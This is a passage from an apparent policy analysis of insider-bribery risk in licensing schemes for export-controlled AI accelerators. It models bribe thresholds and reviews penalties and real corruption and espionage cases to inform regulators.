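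A flaw in the firmware would be more useful to the buyer than physical tampering, because one flaw could unlock every chip that ran the same version. Companies known as exploit brokers buy undisclosed software flaws and working ways to use them, then sell them mainly to governments, and some publish the prices they will pay. In 2024 Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for the most powerful attacks on phones.

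There appears to be no published price for a flaw in accelerator firmware. If the buyer could get one for $20 million, it would cost $2,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $200 per chip for 100,000. Limit-removing firmware that seemed to be worth $4.1 billion a year would then be worth about $20 million, because the buyer could use the flaw to remove the limits instead.

That is probably too low. The published prices are what brokers pay researchers, and the brokers' customers may pay more. A seller who knew what 100,000 accelerators could earn would ask for much more than the price of a phone exploit. A usable flaw may also not exist, or may take a long time to find.

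A buyer whose 10,000 B300s have already stopped loses about $34 million a month at the April rent. If finding a flaw took three months and cost $20 million, the total cost would be about $122 million, and the buyer might pay an insider up to that amount instead. On the same assumptions, the limit for a fleet of 100,000 would be just over $1 billion. But a buyer who looked for a flaw before the chips stopped would avoid most of this cost.

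Whether flaws are available is therefore the biggest uncertainty in the value of firmware, much bigger than whether a GPU rents for $5 or $10 an hour. Careful firmware testing also has a side effect similar to that of the remote-access rule, because the harder the firmware is to break, the more a buyer would pay an insider to sign an unauthorized image.

### How long the signature would stay useful

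The annual figures assume the computing continues for a full year, but with chip licenses it might end much sooner. If the regulator discovered the fraud after one round of sample licenses, the buyer would have received 163 hours on each chip, worth $7.6 million in total at the April rent.

Suppose instead that the insider signs a month of licenses at a time, and that each month there is a 10% chance that the regulator notices and stops it. The buyer could expect about 7.2 months of computing in the first year, worth $244 million instead of $407 million. If the chance were 50% a month, the buyer could expect two months, worth $68 million. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the drop in value shows how much a regulator could gain from checking its own records every month. Applying the 10% chance to the $313 million limit set by smuggled replacements gives about $187 million, a reasonable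 middle estimate for the year of licenses at April prices.

Discovery would matter less if the insider had signed a large stock of licenses in advance. The regulator can't recall them, so a year's worth of stored licenses would still allow a year of computing. An expiry date, which Petrie's sample license lacks, would help only if the chip had a clock that its owner could not set back. The variant in which the chip makes a new request each time it starts would help more, because nobody could sign those requests in advance.

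In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current license, which would reduce the value of a stock of licenses. If 10,000 chips were on average halfway through their licenses, one power failure would cost the buyer about $3.8 million at the April rent.

An unauthorized firmware image would stay useful for much longer, since owners of smuggled chips would refuse any update that blocked it. The manufacturer could still set new chips to reject the image before shipping them. Early discovery would therefore limit how many chips the image could unlock, but would do little about those already running it.

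For those chips, the main limit is age. An H100 now has an implied rent of $2.95 an hour, a little over a quarter of the figure for a B300. If B300 rents fell by 30% a year from the April level, three years of computing on 100,000 chips would be worth about $8.9 billion before allowing for alternatives. Even without a competing software flaw, no single buyer could count on collecting all of that, because the fleet would probably have many owners. Once the file began to circulate, they could copy it from one another instead of paying the person who bribed the insider.

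### Resellers, laboratories and governments

A reseller cares about the margin on each chip. If a locked B300 sold in China for, say, $20,000 and a working one for $125,000, a reseller with limit-removing firmware could make up to $105,000 per chip. A one-week license would be nearly worthless to a reseller, because customers would not pay much for a chip that was about to stop working. Resellers would therefore mainly want firmware. They would also have to sell the chips gradually, since 100,000 extra B300s would push down the price.

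A laboratory may pay well above the market rent to avoid a delay. EconoTimes reports that US limits on computing could push the release of Z.AI's next model from November into 2027 and stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Moonshot also plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early next year, when a late model could cost it far more than a few months' rent. Even companies that can buy B300s legally now wait 26 to 40 weeks for new orders. At the April rent, leaving 10,000 chips idle for that long would cost between $200 million and $310 million.

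For a government that wanted the computing for military use, the gain might have no market price, but the other routes would still limit what it needed to pay. A government may also have cheaper routes than a company does, such as its own hackers or the power to take over chips that domestic firms are already running. Beijing also told customs to block H200s that Chinese companies were allowed to buy, so it evidently isn't willing to pay any price for Nvidia's chips.

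## What an insider earns and stands to lose

A year of licenses for 10,000 halted chips might be worth $187 million to a buyer, but an insider could accept a much smaller bribe. The amount depends on what the insider would lose if caught and how likely that is. A senior engineer at Nvidia might lose roughly $10 million to $20 million. A government official would probably lose less, mainly because officials earn less.

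### The minimum acceptable bribe

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and resources on something else. On this account, people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same.

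Suppose an insider is considering a bribe B. The detection probability p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish an insider who takes a bribe. In that case the insider forfeits the bribe and suffers a loss L, which includes lost pay and time in prison. Otherwise the insider keeps the money. Either way there is a personal cost of disloyalty M, such as guilt or constant worry, expressed in dollars. The expected gain is:

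(1 − p)B − pL − M

The minimum acceptable bribe is the value of B at which this gain is zero:

minimum acceptable bribe = (pL + M) / (1 − p)

If L is $20 million and M is zero, the minimum bribe is about $2.2 million when p is 0.1, $20 million when p is 0.5 and $180 million when p is 0.9. A positive M raises all three figures. For example, if M is $5 million, the minimum when p is 0.5 rises to $30 million.

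Detection matters more than punishment in this formula. When M is zero, doubling L doubles the minimum bribe, but doubling p from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies it by six, because the insider is more likely to suffer the loss and less likely to keep the money. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects crime more than its severity does, though he found that none of the prominent theories of his time explained why.

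The result depends heavily on the insider forfeiting the bribe. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, a person convicted of violating the controls must give up any property traceable to the gross proceeds, but the government has to find the money first. If the insider could keep the whole bribe even after a conviction, the minimum bribe would be pL + M. At a detection probability of 0.9, that is $18 million instead of $180 million.

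### What engineers and officials earn

Nvidia's median employee received $282,050 in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of jobs and counts stock at its value on the day Nvidia granted it. Shares that vested that year rose from an average of about $39 each when granted to about $152 when employees received them, according to *Stock-Based Compensation*, a note in the company's annual filing.

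Nvidia's stock awards generally vest over four years, and only if the employee stays. At the end of the fiscal year, employees held 189 million unvested shares, worth about $35 billion at the closing price of $187.67. If Nvidia had around 40,000 employees, that was an average of nearly $900,000 each. An engineer who went to prison for selling a signature would lose their unvested shares.

Top executives have far more at stake. The four executives below Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each had between $94 million and $107 million in unvested stock in January 2026. An executive with $100 million to lose and a 50% chance of being punished would need a bribe of at least $100 million. But a buyer would presumably approach someone closer to the signing key, who might be several levels lower in the company.

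An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security earns much less. On the General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional federal staff, a specialist or manager in Washington earns from roughly $120,000 at grade 13 to just under $200,000 at the top of grade 15. Nvidia's median employee earns over 40% more than the best-paid official on the scale. The official would probably keep their pension after a bribery conviction alone, because federal law takes pensions away mainly for crimes such as treason and espionage.

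### Maximum penalties

On paper, either insider could face decades in prison. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum of 20 years and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. It also makes it illegal to "service" an item knowing that it was exported unlawfully. Signing firmware for smuggled chips would probably count as servicing, although no court has decided this.

The other charges depend on where the insider works. An official who took money for a signature would be guilty of bribery, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, a fine of three times the bribe and a ban from federal office. No general federal law prohibits bribing a company's employee. Prosecutors instead use wire fraud, on the theory that the employee cheated the employer of honest services, or the Travel Act, which covers interstate or foreign travel and communications in aid of certain crimes, including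 bribery that breaks state law.

| Charge | Who could face it | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Either insider | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | Mainly the company employee | 20 years |
| Bribery of a public official | The official | 15 years |
| Economic espionage | Anyone who takes trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | Anyone who takes trade secrets for another's commercial benefit | 10 years |
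| Travel Act, for bribery | Mainly the company employee | 5 years |

The two trade-secret charges, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, may not apply in every case. An insider who copied the private key would be taking a trade secret, but one who signed a file and handed it over might not be.

Civil penalties can be larger than the criminal fines. BIS's *Penalties* page gives a maximum per violation of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $20 million transaction, the maximum would be $40 million. Few engineers and hardly any officials could pay that much, and doubling a fine that already takes everything a person owns doesn't make it a stronger deterrent.

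### Actual sentences

Judges rarely come close to these maximums. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Bribery Offenses* reports that in fiscal 2025 the average sentence for bribery was 21 months, and 28% of offenders did not go to prison. The federal guidelines recommended at least 42 months on average. About a fifth of offenders got a reduction for helping prosecutors, which cut their sentences by an average of 77%. The Commission's *National Defense Offenses* gives an average sentence of 23 months for the category that includes export-control violations.

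These averages would understate the prison term a corrupt signer could expect. The guidelines recommend longer terms for larger sums, and the median bribery case involved only $43,800, with just 5% of cases involving more than $1.5 million. A judge would probably also consider that the signature had restarted thousands of smuggled chips.

Even so, cases involving valuable technology have ended in short sentences. The closest recent example is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working for two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). The maximum sentences totaled 175 years.

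In August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft counts survived, and on September 1 Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500.

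Ding is appealing. His losses go beyond the sentence because the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He took files for his own ventures rather than selling access to a signing key, so a court might treat a bribed signer more harshly.

Other sentences vary widely:

- Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, from a research company in the Los Angeles area, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.
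- Gregory Munoz, a salesperson at a Massachusetts biochemical company, got 18 months for conspiracy to commit wire fraud and had to forfeit $100,000. Trade Law Daily reports that prosecutors linked the company to an illegal export scheme involving China.
- In a case about export-controlled chips, the trial court first sentenced a defendant named Shih to 63 months, above the recommended 46 to 57, as the Ninth Circuit recounts.
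- An Israeli citizen working in Arizona who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data got only the time he had already served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

An insider who knew these cases might expect a few years in prison, with some chance of a much longer term.

### Estimating the loss

The table below gives a rough estimate of L for two insiders who sign. The engineer earns $500,000 a year and has $1.5 million in unvested stock, both assumed figures for a senior specialist. The official earns $180,000 a year. Each had planned to work for another 15 years. After a conviction, the engineer could earn $100,000 a year and the official $60,000. Both expect five years in prison if convicted, and each values avoiding a year in prison at $1 million, in addition to the lost pay.

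| | Senior engineer at Nvidia | Official at the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings over 15 years | $6 million | $1.8 million |
| Unvested stock | $1.5 million | None |
| Five years in prison | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fines and legal costs | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total loss (L)** | **$13.5 million** | **$7.8 million** |
| Minimum bribe if p = 0.1 | $1.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Minimum bribe if p = 0.5 | $13.5 million | $7.8 million |
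| Minimum bribe if p = 0.9 | $122 million | $70 million |

The value of a year in prison is the least certain input, and it makes up most of the official's loss. With the average bribery sentence of 21 months, L falls to about $10 million for the engineer and $4.6 million for the official. With the 20-year maximum, it rises to $28.5 million and $22.8 million. The round figure of $20 million is therefore high for either insider, unless they expect an unusually severe sentence or the engineer has much more stock.

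If both face the same chance of detection, the official is cheaper to bribe in every case. But the official would have to sign thousands of times, and so could easily face a higher chance of detection than an engineer who signs one firmware image. At a detection probability of 0.7, the official's minimum bribe would be $18.2 million, more than the engineer's at 0.5.

The regulator would have to catch and punish about 96% of corrupt signers to make one official refuse $187 million on financial grounds alone. For the engineer, the figure is about 93%.

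### Would higher pay help?

Raising the official's salary is an obvious response, and a well-known economic argument supports it. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two ways a government could pay its enforcers so that they would turn down bribes. The first, an early version of what economists call an efficiency wage, was to monitor enforcers and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. The second was to give them a share of the compensation that victims claim, so that enforcing the law would itself pay well.

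The wage argument is the bribe formula turned around. If dismissal is the only punishment, the official loses the premium, meaning the difference between the government salary and the best alternative. The premium that would just deter a bribe b is:

premium = b(1 − p) / p

Each dollar of pay premium deters one dollar of bribe when the probability of detection is 0.5 and nine dollars when it is 0.9, so higher pay works best where monitoring is already good.

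In Becker and Stigler's two-period model, an official in the second period is about to leave and has no future salary to lose, so that period's pay premium must deter a bribe by itself. An official in the first period already risks losing the later premium and needs little extra pay, or none if interest is ignored. The government can therefore save most of the premium for the end of a career, for example as a pension that a corrupt official would forfeit. Ordinary federal pensions don't serve this purpose well, because most bribery convictions don't affect them.

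The premium for a chip-license signer would be very large. At a detection probability of 0.9, an official would have to stand to lose $20.8 million to be deterred from taking a $187 million bribe. The official in the table already stands to lose $7.8 million, so the premium would have to add the other $13 million, or about $870,000 a year for 15 years. That would raise the official's pay to more than $1 million a year. If ten people had authority to sign, their premiums would cost $130 million over the 15 years. At a detection probability of 0.5, the premium would be about $179 million per person.

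Congress is unlikely to approve anything close to this, but a smaller raise would still help against smaller bribes. An extra $50,000 a year would add $750,000 to the official's loss over 15 years. That would raise the minimum bribe by $6.75 million if p were 0.9, but by only about $83,000 if p were 0.1. For most budgets, better monitoring looks like a better use of the money.

A cheaper way to increase the loss would be a bond, a deposit that the employee forfeits if the employer discovers misconduct. Dickens, Katz and Lang (2021) point out that a larger bond costs the employer nothing, while monitoring is expensive, which implies that employers should demand huge bonds and hardly monitor anyone. But few people could put up $20 million to take a job. Unvested stock avoids this problem because the employer funds it. Nvidia's engineers already have this kind of bond, although Nvidia also pays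 in stock for other reasons.

A government is also limited in how far it can raise L through punishment. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that notions of fairness and constitutional limits require governments to make the punishment fit the crime. A 100-year sentence for one false signature would in theory make up for a low chance of detection, but courts would be unlikely to impose it.

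High pay might also deter bribery because a well-paid employee has less use for the bribe, while part of the punishment, such as prison, hurts as much as ever. Rasmusen (1992) calls this the satiation model. This effect would make the gap between the two insiders wider than the table suggests. An engineer who has already received several million dollars in Nvidia stock may not find another $1.5 million worth the worry, even if detection is unlikely. For the official, $900,000 might pay off a mortgage and put two children through college.

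### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats insiders as risk-neutral, so a 50% chance of $20 million is worth $10 million to them. Most people would prefer the certain $10 million. Suppose an insider has $25 million in lifetime wealth, counting future earnings and the value placed on staying out of prison, and would lose $20 million of it if caught. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to this person, a common assumption in economics. The minimum bribe is then about $5 million when p is 0.1, compared with $2.2 million for a risk-neutral insider. It rises to $100 million when p is 0.5 and to nearly $49 trillion, more than any buyer could pay, when p is 0.9.

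Actual bribe-takers seem much less cautious than the official in the example. The median federal bribery case involved $43,800, far below any minimum in the table. The official would accept that amount only if the chance of detection were below 1%. Those offenders may have had less to lose, expected lighter punishment, or not thought it through. The sentencing data cover only people who were caught, so they may overrepresent the careless.

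Debt can also lower the threshold. An insider who owes $500,000 and is about to lose a house may value the first $500,000 of a bribe at far more than its face value. A grievance can make M negative, because the insider would enjoy harming the employer. If L is $20 million and p is 0.1, the expected loss is $2 million, so an insider who valued revenge at $2 million would sign for nothing.

Fleeing abroad reduces the chance of punishment, but the insider then certainly loses the job and any unvested stock. If fleeing cut the chance of prison from 50% to 10%, the engineer's minimum bribe would fall from $13.5 million to about $9 million and the official's from $7.8 million to about $2.7 million. The official's falls further because the official has less to give up. Courts can sometimes prevent flight after an arrest. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports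 that in October 2026 a court kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody on charges of hiding a recording device in a conference room, after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia."

A foreign government that threatened an insider's relatives would not need to offer any money, so a higher salary would do little to protect against this kind of coercion.

Some people would refuse any sum. For them M is effectively infinite, and neither salary nor the probability of detection affects their decision. No one can reliably identify these people in advance, and a regulator that relied on their honesty would need everyone who can sign alone to be one of them.

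## What bribed insiders have been paid in known cases

Known cases suggest that the size of a bribe depends more on the insider's job than on the value of the access. A junior IT worker in Brazil got about $2,700 for access that thieves used to take roughly $140 million. A senior manager at an American defense contractor got up to $4 million for software whose theft cost his employer $35 million. Both sums are well below the $7.8 million to $13.5 million that the two signing insiders would need if they had a 50% chance of being punished. But the records include few people who refused a bribe or took one without being caught.

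### Unlocked phones at AT&T

The closest precedent for a corrupt license signer is a scheme at the American phone company AT&T. AT&T sold phones at a subsidy or on installment plans and locked them to its network until the customer had paid. Employees at a call center in Bothell, Washington, could remove the lock. Starting in 2012, a Pakistani man named Muhammad Fahd sold unlocking services online and paid some of these employees to unlock phones that did not qualify. He sent them lists of the phones' identification numbers, much as a buyer of chip licenses would send a list of device IDs.

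The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* reports that the bribes totaled more than $1 million. One employee received $428,500 over five years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). That is about $86,000 a year, probably more than the job paid.

AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and $201.5 million in unpaid installments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. If the bribes came to $1 million, they were about 0.5% of the loss, or 53 cents a phone. AT&T lost about $106 a phone, not counting service contracts. GeekWire reports that the indictment had earlier put the loss much lower, at more than $5 million a year, which would make the bribes about 4% of the total loss.

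Fahd made far less than AT&T lost. Prosecutors traced at least $5.3 million to him in limited records, according to the Associated Press in *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud*. The bribes were about a fifth of that. Most of the value went to the phones' owners, who stopped paying AT&T. Someone who resold chip licenses might also collect only part of their value, but a laboratory that unlocked its own chips would keep all of it and could afford a larger bribe.

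In the spring of 2013, AT&T introduced a stricter unlocking system, which made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones. Fahd hired a developer to write malware and paid employees to install it on AT&T's computers, so that he could unlock phones himself from Pakistan. Similarly, if a chip regulator tightened its approval process, a buyer might pay someone to compromise the computer that signs the licenses.

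AT&T's engineers eventually noticed how many unlocks were coming from Bothell. After an internal investigation in 2015, the company fired and sued several employees. Prosecutors date the conspiracy from 2012 to 2017, so it continued despite the new system and the loss of some of its insiders. A corrupt license signer would leave a similar trail, but a regulator would notice it only by checking its log.

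Fahd was sentenced to 12 years in prison and ordered to repay more than $200 million. The insiders received much lighter penalties. His main contact at AT&T was sentenced to 18 months, close to the federal average for bribery, and two others received probation. Three former employees also agreed to pay the bribe money back to AT&T (Schneier 2019, *AT&T Employees Took Bribes to Unlock Smartphones*).

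### Low-paid workers with valuable access

The smallest bribe led to one of the largest thefts. C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. One of its IT workers, who had recently moved into a junior development job, had a login that gave access to those connections. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* reports that he told police he sold it to hackers for about $2,700 in two payments. CyberInsider reports that the payments were 5,000 reais for the login and 10,000 for further technical help.

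The hackers took about 800 million reais ($140 million) from six financial institutions, though other reports put the theft at around $100 million. The bribe was about 0.002% of the larger figure. Investigators froze roughly half of the money, according to Bitdefender, so the bribe was about 0.004% of what the thieves kept.

Police arrested the worker in early July 2025, within days of the attack becoming public. If a conviction would cost him just $100,000 in lost pay and freedom, the $2,700 bribe was worth taking only if his chance of conviction was below 3%. He may have badly misjudged the risk or not known what the hackers planned.

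The bribes paid for customer data from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, were also large relative to the recipients' pay but small relative to the damage. Coinbase used support agents in Indore, India, who worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs and could view customers' records. According to teiss, they typically earned $500 to $700 a month. Fortune (2025) reports that a complaint filed on behalf of customers alleges hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. One photograph would have earned an agent the equivalent of nine to twelve days' pay.

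The hackers used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and teiss puts its cost at $400 million. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* says the complaint estimates the bribes at $500,000 or more, which would be about 0.1% of that cost.

The total may be too low, because one agent's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. At $200 each, those records would have brought in $2 million, unless the hackers paid for only some of them. These are plaintiffs' allegations, and no court has established what anyone received.

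Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the agent was arrested in January 2025. TaskUs dismissed more than 200 employees who had worked on the Coinbase account, though many may have had nothing to do with the thefts.

### Senior employees who sold secrets

Peter Williams's case is a better guide to what bribing a firmware signer might cost. He was a general manager at Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. From 2022 to 2025 he used his access to a secure network to steal at least eight software components and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government.

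The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that the manager sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. How much he received is less clear. The department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* refers to "the promise of millions of dollars," and the judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The contracts also provided for further payments if he gave the broker technical support.

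Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The $4 million is about 11% of that, and $1.3 million is about 4%. The higher figure works out to around $500,000 per component. This looks low beside the $20 million that Operation Zero offered for phone attacks, but a component may be worth much less than a complete attack.

In February 2026 Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison, more than four times the average for bribery. If he had as much to lose as the Nvidia engineer in the earlier estimate ($13.5 million), $4 million would have been worth taking only if he thought his chance of being punished was below about 23%. For $1.3 million, the limit would be about 9%.

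In a Korean case, a former Samsung Electronics researcher leaked the company's process for making DRAM chips, the main type of computer memory, after moving to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. The court identified him only by his surname, Jeon. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* describes the leaked material as more than 600 detailed manufacturing steps.

CXMT paid a former Samsung Electronics researcher about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) over six years, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). That is about $330,000 a year. At least some of it was presumably ordinary pay for his new job, so the price of the secrets alone was lower.

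Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.08 billion, developing the technology. Jeon's payment was about 0.2% of that, although development cost is a poor measure of what a competitor gains from a leak. PC Gamer's *'We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment'* reports that the court called it "questionable" whether Samsung had paid him enough to keep its secrets. The court still sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that an appeals court reduced the sentence to five years in October.

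Prosecutors say a more senior insider, a former Samsung executive and department head named Kim, received much more than Jeon. Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, reports that Jeon was charged with acting together with Kim. Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* says Kim received assets worth several tens of billions of won, which would be at least $13 million, or seven times Jeon's total. After a retrial, Kim was sentenced to six years and four months and fined 200 million won (about $135,000).

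Money may not explain every leak of this kind. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former engineer at ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, to three years for sharing technology with Russia. Euronews (2025) reports that the court acquitted him of receiving payment for it.

### The Tesla employee who reported the offer

In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, tried to bribe an employee at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada who had access to the company's network. He wanted the employee to install malware that would steal data, which Kriuchkov's group would then threaten to publish unless Tesla paid a ransom.

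In a failed ransomware plot against Tesla, a Russian national promised an employee $1 million once the malware was in place, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020). SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives the offer as $500,000. Latin Times reports that the group behind the plot expected a ransom of around $4 million, so the bribe would have been 13% to 25% of the proceeds.

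The employee told Tesla, which contacted the FBI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Agents arrested Kriuchkov that August. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to time served, and was deported.

The Kriuchkov case doesn't show what the employee would have done if Kriuchkov had opened with $1 million, or with $10 million. Fortune (2020) dates the final offer of $1 million to August 18, when the FBI was already listening to the meetings, and the employee had made up his mind before he heard that figure.

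The case does show that a generous bribe can fail because the person offered it reports the offer. Anyone trying to buy a signature faces this reporting risk, but we can't estimate its size from one case.

### What American spies were paid

A larger set of cases comes from the Defense Department's research on espionage. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, using public sources. The payments are known for 172 of them:

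| Payment | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 41 | 34 | 94 |
| Under $1,000 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

More than half of the offenders received nothing. About half of those unpaid offenders were caught before they could hand anything over, so the lack of payment doesn't show that they were willing to work for free. Another quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and didn't ask for money.

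Of the 78 who were paid, 60 got less than $100,000. Only four made $1 million or more, among them John Walker, a Navy radioman who sold cryptographic secrets to the Soviet Union. Nobody who started spying after 1990 made $1 million. American military secrets must often have been worth far more than $100,000 to the governments that received them, so these payments also seem to have had little to do with the secrets' value.

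Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people, about half. Among the 67 who began after 1990, the share was 37%, while the share for divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, was 35%. Only seven of the 67 acted for money alone. Many of the others had a further motive, such as resentment of their employer or a wish to please someone.

For insiders like these, an estimate of the bribe needed based only on pay and punishment would be too high, and a regulator that looked only for employees with debts would miss many of them.

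However, Herbig's figures cover more than bribed insiders. They include people who leaked to the press, unregistered foreign agents and exporters who broke export-control laws, some of whom never had a security clearance. Among those who started after 1990, 60% volunteered instead of being recruited. An insider might therefore approach a chip buyer first, and the buyer would then avoid most of the risk of being reported.

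### Whether bribes follow value or pay

The table below compares the corporate cases. Where sources disagree, it uses the larger figure for both the payment and the value.

| Case | Insider's job | Payment | Measure of value | Payment as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&M Software | Junior IT worker | $2,700 | $140 million stolen | 0.002% |
| Coinbase | Support agents | $500,000 or more (alleged) | $400 million cost of the breach | 0.1% |
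| Samsung, Jeon | Researcher | $1.96 million | $1.08 billion development cost | 0.2% |
| AT&T | Call-center workers | Over $1 million | $201.5 million loss | 0.5% |
| Samsung, Kim | Department head | $13 million or more (alleged) | $1.08 billion development cost | At least 1% |
| Trenchant | General manager | Up to $4 million | $35 million loss | Up to 11% |
| Tesla | Plant employee | $1 million (offered) | $4 million expected ransom | 25% |

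Bribes varied widely as a share of what the access was worth. The largest share in the last column is more than 10,000 times the smallest.

Some of that spread exists because the cases measure value differently. They use AT&T's loss, Samsung's development cost and the thieves' haul in Brazil, but a buyer cares only about its own gain. The AT&T bribes were about a fifth of what prosecutors could trace to Fahd, close to the Tesla offer of up to a quarter of the expected ransom. But the Brazilian share, which is already based on the buyer's gain, is the smallest of all.

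The insider's position explains the payments better. The junior IT worker got thousands of dollars, the best-paid AT&T employee got hundreds of thousands, and the researcher and the general manager got millions. The two Samsung insiders come closest to a controlled comparison, since they sold secrets about the same kind of technology to the same company. Kim, the more senior of the two, allegedly got at least seven times as much, but that may be because Kim had more to sell.

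This is roughly what the bribe formula predicts for people with less to lose. A low-paid worker may also not know what the access is worth. A firmware signer at Nvidia would know that B300 servers sell for millions of dollars in Shenzhen, and could demand a much larger share than the worker in Brazil did.

A promised bribe is also worth less than its face value, because an insider can't sue a buyer who doesn't pay. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of being paid would value Kriuchkov's $1 million at $500,000, before counting the risk of prison. An insider who distrusted the buyer would ask for more, or for payment in advance.

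The shares in the table vary too much to help much in estimating a bribe from the buyer with 10,000 halted chips. Applied to the $187 million that a year of licenses might be worth, they give anywhere from about $3,600 to $47 million. AT&T's 0.5% gives about $900,000, which happens to match the official's minimum when the chance of punishment is 10%. The estimates based on pay and punishment are also uncertain, but they give a range that a regulator could plan around.

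### Bribes that leave no record

An accepted bribe shows only that the insider's minimum was no higher than the payment. The AT&T employee who took $428,500 might have settled for $50,000. Refusals would show how high the minimum can go, but people who quietly say no rarely end up in court records. Known payments therefore probably understate what a typical employee would demand.

Undiscovered bribes could be larger or smaller than the known ones. The AT&T and Coinbase schemes involved thousands of separate acts, and each act was another chance to get caught. A single signature on a firmware image would leave much less evidence. If one-time sales usually go undetected, we can learn little from the public cases about what insiders charge for them. Investigators may also find only part of the money, as they probably did with Fahd.

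Few of the insiders in these cases were highly paid, and it is hard to tell why. Highly paid insiders may refuse more often, demand more than buyers will pay, or hide the money better. There are also far fewer general managers than call-center workers, so we would expect fewer cases involving them even if both groups were equally corrupt. The Williams and Kim cases show that senior people can be dishonest, but two cases can't establish how common that is.

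Buyers also choose whom to approach. When hundreds of employees have the same access, a buyer needs only the one who will accept the smallest bribe. Suppose one employee in 20 would accept a given bribe. The chance that a group of 200 includes at least one such person is over 99.9%, but for a group of ten it is about 40%. The buyer would still have to find that person, and anyone who refused could report the offer. If only ten people can sign chip licenses, the smaller group is likely to make a bribe cost more than in a call center, whatever the salaries.

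The published accounts of the corporate cases mention no second person who had to approve what the insider did. The bribed employees at AT&T and TaskUs had accomplices, but an AT&T employee could unlock a phone alone, and a TaskUs employee could photograph a record alone. Corruption still spread among colleagues at both companies. Fahd paid some of his early recruits to identify others who might take bribes, and the Coinbase complaint alleges that team leaders and operations managers took part. If a regulator picked both of its signers from the same small team, they might know each other well enough for one to try recruiting the other.

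## How a second signer changes the price of a bribe

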